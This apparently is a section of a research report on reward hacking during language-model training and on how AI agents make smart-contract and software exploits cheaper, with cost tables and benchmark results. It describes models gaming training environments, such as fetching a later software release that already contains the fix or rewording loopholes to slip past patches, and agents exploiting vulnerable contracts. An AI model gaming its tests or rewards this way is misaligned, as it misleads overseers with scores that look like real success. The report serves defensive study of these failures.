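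This complicates the prediction by Gao and colleagues that k rounds of retraining could make the peak true reward k times as high. They assumed that each round would build on the last, an arrangement that failed here. But Wolf and colleagues let their policies overoptimize in every round, so stopping each round near its peak might work better. Their gold model's corrections are also more reliable than those of human labelers, who get tired and can be misled by persuasive answers.

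### Patching tests and environments

Patching usually requires someone to find the exploit first. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a language model as an agent, describes a "hack agent" used only to find exploits in the training environments. In one such exploit, the model being trained on a software repair task looked for a later release of the same program, which would probably already contain the fix. Developers first block the routes they know about. The hack agent then checks those routes and searches for others, and the developers patch what it finds. The agent uncovered many exploits that had never appeared in training, and the developers repeated the cycle until it could not find any more.

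Several patches together can work much better than any one of them. Thaman's full set of changes to the benchmark's environments reduced exploits by 87.7%, while protecting the grading system alone reduced them by 41.5% and limiting file access alone by 36.9%. Blocking one route left others that the models could use. A model that continued to train in the patched environments might also have found new routes.

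A patch can also fail without anyone noticing. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) studied coding tasks whose tests accepted incorrect solutions. One AI model wrote new tests, and another judged whether each would block a known exploit. A working test must accept the correct solution and reject the exploit, so running it on both usually shows whether it works. This check gave a clear answer in 61 cases where the judge had approved the test, and the judge was wrong in 30 of them. Only one of the seven tasks that the judge reported as repaired had been repaired.

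#### Do new exploits replace the old ones?

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, patched every successful exploit and kept training. They built simulated versions of real regulations, such as US drug patent law, and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. A 30-billion-parameter model wrote plans to score highly under the rules, and a second model simulated the outcome. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a written rule against it, and later plans that broke that rule received no reward.

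After ten rounds, the plans had used loopholes corresponding to 61% of the removed amendments. In the drug patent simulation, the first patch matched a 2003 law that stopped companies from repeatedly delaying a generic competitor. The next patches limited payments to competitors for staying out of the market, a practice the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches resembled bills that Congress has not passed. The model may have been exposed to these reforms before training, but the sequence shows how closing one loophole can lead a search to the next.

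The researchers extended training to 100 rounds in five of the simulations. The highest scores mostly came early, but the number of loopholes kept growing until the end. Many of the later loopholes used the same mechanism as before, reworded to comply with the patches, which often banned the visible form of a strategy without changing what made it profitable.

Part of this persistence comes from the training method. The reward depended on how a plan's score ranked within its group, with a bonus for beating the previous record. A loophole with a low score could still earn a high reward if the other plans scored even lower. The incentive to keep searching therefore didn't fall with the scores, whereas shrinking profits in a market eventually drive traders away.

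The trained model also found more of the real loopholes than the untrained one. Drawing many plans from the untrained model covered 54% of the amendments, and prompting it with the growing list of patches covered 43%. On invented regulations, training had no consistent advantage. Still, the result is a reason for caution about MiMo's procedure, because a policy that learns during training may eventually find exploits that the hack agent could not. The MiMo team also audits its environments throughout training, which addresses some of that risk.

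### When patching keeps pace

Patching can eventually exhaust the exploits if most patches work and each working patch leads to fewer than one new exploit on average. Suppose a patch fails with probability f, and a working patch leads to g new exploits. The average number of patches needed to deal with one exploit and everything that follows from it is

1 / [ (1 − f)(1 − g) ]

| Patches that fail | New exploits per working patch | Patches needed |
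|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 6 in 7 | 0.5 | 14 |
| Any share | 1 or more | No limit |

The failure rate of six in seven comes from the coding audit. Running each new test before accepting it would catch most such failures immediately. The value of g is harder to know. The growing count in Liu, Mou and colleagues' experiment could mean that patches created new loopholes, or that the regulations had many to begin with. Patches that remove the mechanism, for instance by denying write access to the tests, should lead to fewer new exploits than patches that ban a particular command.

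Developers don't have to remove every exploit. When rewards vary in size, they can leave exploits that earn less than doing the task as intended. In a pass-or-fail test, any exploit that passes earns the full reward, so patching helps by leaving only exploits that are too rare for the model to find during training.

Developers also have to patch an exploit before it spreads. Suppose an exploit's share of the answers grows by 28% per batch, the fastest that DAPO's clipping allows for a single token, and a reviewer reads 100 random answers from each batch. On average, the reviewer will have seen the exploit once by the time its share reaches about 0.2%. The developer then has about 22 batches to install a working patch before the exploit makes up half the answers. Reading ten times as many answers would give the developer only about nine more batches, and the developer gets no warning if the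 reviewer doesn't recognize the exploit.

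## Software flaws as AI makes exploits cheaper

Patching only works if the developer fixes a flaw before someone exploits it, and AI is making exploits cheaper to find. Software is a good place to measure this because attackers and defenders both pay to search for flaws. Smart contracts are the clearest case, since each exploit is worth a known sum.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to rules in its code. If the code lets a stranger withdraw other people's funds, the blockchain carries out the withdrawal, even if the programmer didn't intend to allow it. The written rules stand in for the intended ones, much as a proxy reward stands in for the true reward. Gervais and Zhou (2025) report in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* that smart contracts hold more than $111 billion and have lost more than $11.59 billion to attacks.

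### Flash loans removed the need for capital

Flash loans largely remove the capital limits that hold back ordinary arbitrage. A blockchain transaction either completes in full or has no effect, and a flash loan must be repaid before the transaction that issued it ends. If the borrower can't repay, the whole transaction fails and the money never leaves the lender.

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*, explain that the lender therefore needs no collateral and can lend its entire pool to anyone. The largest pool held over $1 billion in September 2020 and charged a 0.09% fee. Borrowing $10 million for one transaction would cost $9,000, so an exploit that needs that much money is profitable if it gains more than $9,000 plus the transaction fee.

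Two attacks in February 2020 required little money. By Qin and colleagues' count, the attackers paid less than $135 in transaction fees for each attack and earned about $350,000 and $635,000. The researchers calculated that better-chosen amounts would have raised the profits to about $830,000 and $1.1 million.

Flash loans also have ordinary uses. In July 2020, a trader borrowed about $2 million, bought a currency on one market, sold it on another and kept $16,182. The trader in Ubid shares had to sell when the price gap widened, but a flash-loan trade opens and closes before the price can move. This protection covers only trades that fit in one transaction. One of the February attackers also took two days to repay an ordinary loan and risked losing the collateral in the meantime.

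### What it costs to find a vulnerable contract

For an attacker who doesn't need capital, the main remaining difficulty is finding a flaw. Gervais and Zhou built an AI agent that reads a contract's code, writes a possible exploit, tests it on a simulated copy of the blockchain and tries again if it fails. They ran it with six language models on 36 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2021 and 2025. It succeeded on 26 and took a simulated $9.33 million, $8.59 million of it from a single contract.

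A run cost between $0.01 and $3.59 on average, depending on the model. The most expensive model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in 54% of its runs, so each success cost about $6.60. But all the contracts tested were known to be vulnerable. A real attacker would spend most of the money on contracts with nothing to exploit.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured this larger cost in a project for Anthropic in late 2025. They ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, again in simulation, and it found two it could exploit.

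| | |
|---|---|
| Average cost per run | $1.22 |
| Total cost | $3,476 |
| Cost per vulnerable contract found | $1,738 |
| Average revenue per exploit | $1,847 |
| Average profit per exploit | $109 |

If c is the cost of a run and h is the share of runs that find an exploit, an attack breaks even when the average exploit earns

c/h = $1.22 × 2,849/2 ≈ $1,738

The average exploit earned only 6% more than the cost of finding a vulnerable contract. That cost is very uncertain because the hit rate is based on two successes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about $480 to $14,000. The calculation leaves out the cost of building the agent and any risk of prosecution.

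The average profit of $109 also depends on nobody else taking the money first. While the researchers were arranging to rescue the money in one contract, an independent security researcher recovered it. An attacker took about $1,000 from the other contract four days after GPT-5 found the flaw. If others had beaten GPT-5 to half of its finds, the average would have been a loss of about $815.

Gervais and Zhou include this competition in their own break-even formula. They assume that an attacker and a defender use the same agent at $3 per scan, and that each has an even chance of finding a flaw first. A successful attacker takes the contract's full value, V. The defender collects a bounty, typically 10% of V. If a fraction ρ of contracts is vulnerable, the two break even at

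attacker: V = 2c/ρ

defender: V = 2c/(0.1ρ)

| Vulnerable contracts | Attacker breaks even at | Defender breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $600,000 | $6 million |

These thresholds are probably too low, because the average o3-pro run cost $3.59 and the formula assumes that a scan never misses a flaw. If each side independently finds a flaw 54% of the time, the attacker wins about 39% of the races, and the $6,000 threshold rises to about $9,100.

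The gap between attackers and defenders applies to outsiders who hunt for bounties, but a contract's owner stands to lose the contract's full value and has to scan only that one contract. If one contract in 1,000 is vulnerable and an attacker would eventually find the flaw, a $3 scan that catches it is worth buying for any contract holding more than $3,000.

### Newer models search better and take more

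Xiao and colleagues also built a benchmark, SCONE-bench, from 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. To limit the chance that models had seen the attacks in training, they looked separately at contracts exploited after the models' training data ended. Over one year, the share of these later contracts that AI agents could exploit rose from 2% to 56%, and the simulated revenue rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million. For the leading models, revenue doubled about every 1.3 months.

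Revenue is an erratic measure, because two contracts accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million, but it reflects how fully a model exploits a flaw, which a success rate does not. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus found more places where the same flaw applied.

The cost of a successful exploit also fell. Across four generations of Claude models released within about six months, the number of tokens needed dropped by 66% or 70%, depending on which of the study's two figures is right. If the cost of every run fell as much, the break-even revenue would drop from $1,738 to between about $520 and $590. Attackers may save less than that, because most of the money is spent on runs that find nothing, and the study measured the drop only for successful runs.

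In a May 2026 follow-up, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues tested models on 12 contracts that had been exploited after the start of that year. They report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model they tested. They put the doubling time since Opus 4.5 at 0.7 months. The $35 million is not directly comparable with the earlier $4.6 million, because the two tests used different contracts holding different amounts of money.

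Attackers may not need the most expensive models. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), another smart-contract benchmark, DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6% on exploitation at $0.37 per case. Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% at $4.45, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.2% at $14.92. DeepSeek's simulated profit was $44.7 million, compared with $45.5 million for Opus.

Some benchmark results overstate what agents can do. In a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, an agent seemed to exploit 10 of 20 contracts, but a flaw in the test had let it look up the real attacks and use them as a guide. Simulations of contracts that nobody has yet attacked, such as the 2,849 in Xiao and colleagues' study, avoid this problem.

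### Most recorded flaws still go unexploited

Exploits outside blockchains seldom have a clear price, but researchers do count them. Publicly disclosed software flaws usually receive a CVE number, an identifier in a shared international catalogue. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by November 13, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). By another count, there were 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck says the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4% over the same period.

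Even if the share of flaws that are exploited stays the same, the number exploited rises with the total. At 1.4%, 48,150 flaws would include about 670 exploited ones, and 100,222 would include about 1,400. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added 324 flaws to its list of exploited ones between January 1 and November 27, 2026, compared with 224 in 2025 (KBY Technologies, *CISA KEV 2026*, 2026). Google reports that the number of exploitations almost doubled (Woollacott, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, 2026).

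*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) shows that the share has been less stable over a longer period, falling from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Between the last two half-years, the number of new CVEs grew by 45%, while the number of newly exploited flaws grew by only 10%.

The November figure may also be out of date. VulnCheck had recorded 495 newly exploited flaws by the end of June, so reaching 1,400 by mid-November would have required about 900 more in four and a half months. Zero Day Clock, a website that combines several catalogues, shows only 674 new listings in the first eight months of the year. Either exploitation jumped in the autumn, or the 1.4% was carried over from midyear and the current share is lower.

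Part of the decline in the share of flaws exploited comes from how people count them. More organizations can now issue CVE numbers, so Zero Day Clock does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* notes that some cataloguers have also added old records. The count of exploited flaws also lags, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication.

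Even so, attackers have not used most of the new flaws. About 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 were exploited within 31 days, almost the same number as in Garrity's figures for 2024 and 2025. Flaws that AI tools discovered were no more attractive to attackers than others. Attackers had exploited 14 of these 1,061 flaws, or 1.3%.

There are several likely reasons why the rest do not pay.

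**Many targets hold little of value.** Xiao and colleagues found that the revenue from exploiting a flaw depended on how much money the contract held and had no meaningful correlation with the flaw's complexity. They considered 23,500 recently traded tokens with public source code, and only 2,849 (12%) had at least $1,000 available to trade against. Their break-even revenue was $1,738, so scanning a contract that could yield only $1,000 loses money on average.

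**A flaw may affect too few systems to be worth exploiting.** An attacker who writes an exploit for ordinary software wants to use it many times, and programs with few users offer little return for the same work. Content management systems, which run a large share of the world's websites, accounted for a third of the newly exploited flaws in Garrity's data.

**Attackers may already have an easier way in.** Someone who can enter a company's network with a stolen password or an old exploit gains little from a new one, and even a thousand new flaws may add almost nothing. This would explain why early exploitation stayed flat as disclosures surged, although Garrity's data don't show what other ways in attackers had.

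Cheaper exploits weaken the first two of these protections. Suppose only contracts holding at least $2,000 are worth attacking, and twice as many hold at least $1,000. Halving the cost of a search then doubles the number worth attacking by adding those that hold between $1,000 and $2,000. Turning a known flaw into a working exploit is also getting cheaper. On ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 patched flaws in widely used software, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 within two hours each, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6. Some standard defenses were turned off for the test, so the numbers would be lower against fully protected systems.

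### Fixing lags behind finding

Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws, but a discovery protects nobody until someone fixes the flaw and users install the fix. The gap between discovery and protection can be large. According to Garrity, Anthropic reported 23,019 findings in May 2026 from Project Glasswing, its program for securing software with Mythos Preview, but by midyear only 126 had led to published CVEs. Attackers had exploited one of those. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs by November 9.

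Those figures overstate the gap somewhat, because not every finding is a real flaw and not every fix receives a CVE number. But someone still has to check each report, write a fix and test it, and so far AI helps less with this work. The best patching result in CyberChainBench was 21.3%, and it fell to 11.1% on hard cases, where the top models still scored above 25% on exploitation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches blocked 98.9% of attacks, but only 1.1% passed the full test, because most also stopped the contract from working for ordinary users.

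Sometimes nobody is available to fix the flaw. Xiao and colleagues tried to warn the developers of both contracts in which GPT-5 found flaws, but one never replied and the other had left no way to be reached.

Gervais and Zhou measured how long real flaws had existed before anyone exploited them, and found that about half had been in public code for more than 24 days. They estimate that an o3-pro agent that starts looking as soon as a flaw appears has a 46.5% chance of finding it before an attacker exploits it. Starting a week later cuts the chance to 21.0%. These estimates come from attacks that happened before such agents were common, and attackers with agents would leave defenders less time.

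Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends that defenders choose which flaws to fix first by ranking them on evidence of exploitation, exposure and potential damage to the business, not on severity score alone. This is reasonable while attackers leave most flaws alone, but the ranking can go out of date quickly. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

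### What carries over to reward functions

The break-even calculation partly applies to reward functions. A flaw in a contract can sit in public code for weeks because searching for it costs too much, then become dangerous when a cheaper or better model arrives. Similarly, an unchanged reward function that was safe with one generation of models may fail with the next. The patching results also apply, since a stricter test that blocks an exploit can reject correct answers too.

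The low exploitation rate of software flaws does not carry over to flaws in a training objective. Attackers ignore most software flaws because they can earn more elsewhere, whereas a policy in training has only the tasks it is given. Every loophole that gets past a pass-or-fail test earns full marks, so there is no large class of flaws too minor to be worth exploiting.

Exploits of contracts also tend to be short-lived, because an attacker can empty a contract only once and the owner soon notices the missing money. An exploit of a frozen reward function can be repeated indefinitely, and its only visible sign may be a rising score, which is also what happens when training succeeds.

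Unlike most defenders of software, developers can search a reward function for flaws before any policy trains on it, and they don't have to persuade anyone else to install the fix. If each scan cost $1.22, as in Xiao and colleagues' study, checking 1,000 coding tasks once would cost about $1,220. But as with MiMo's hack agent, a stronger policy might still find flaws that the scan missed.
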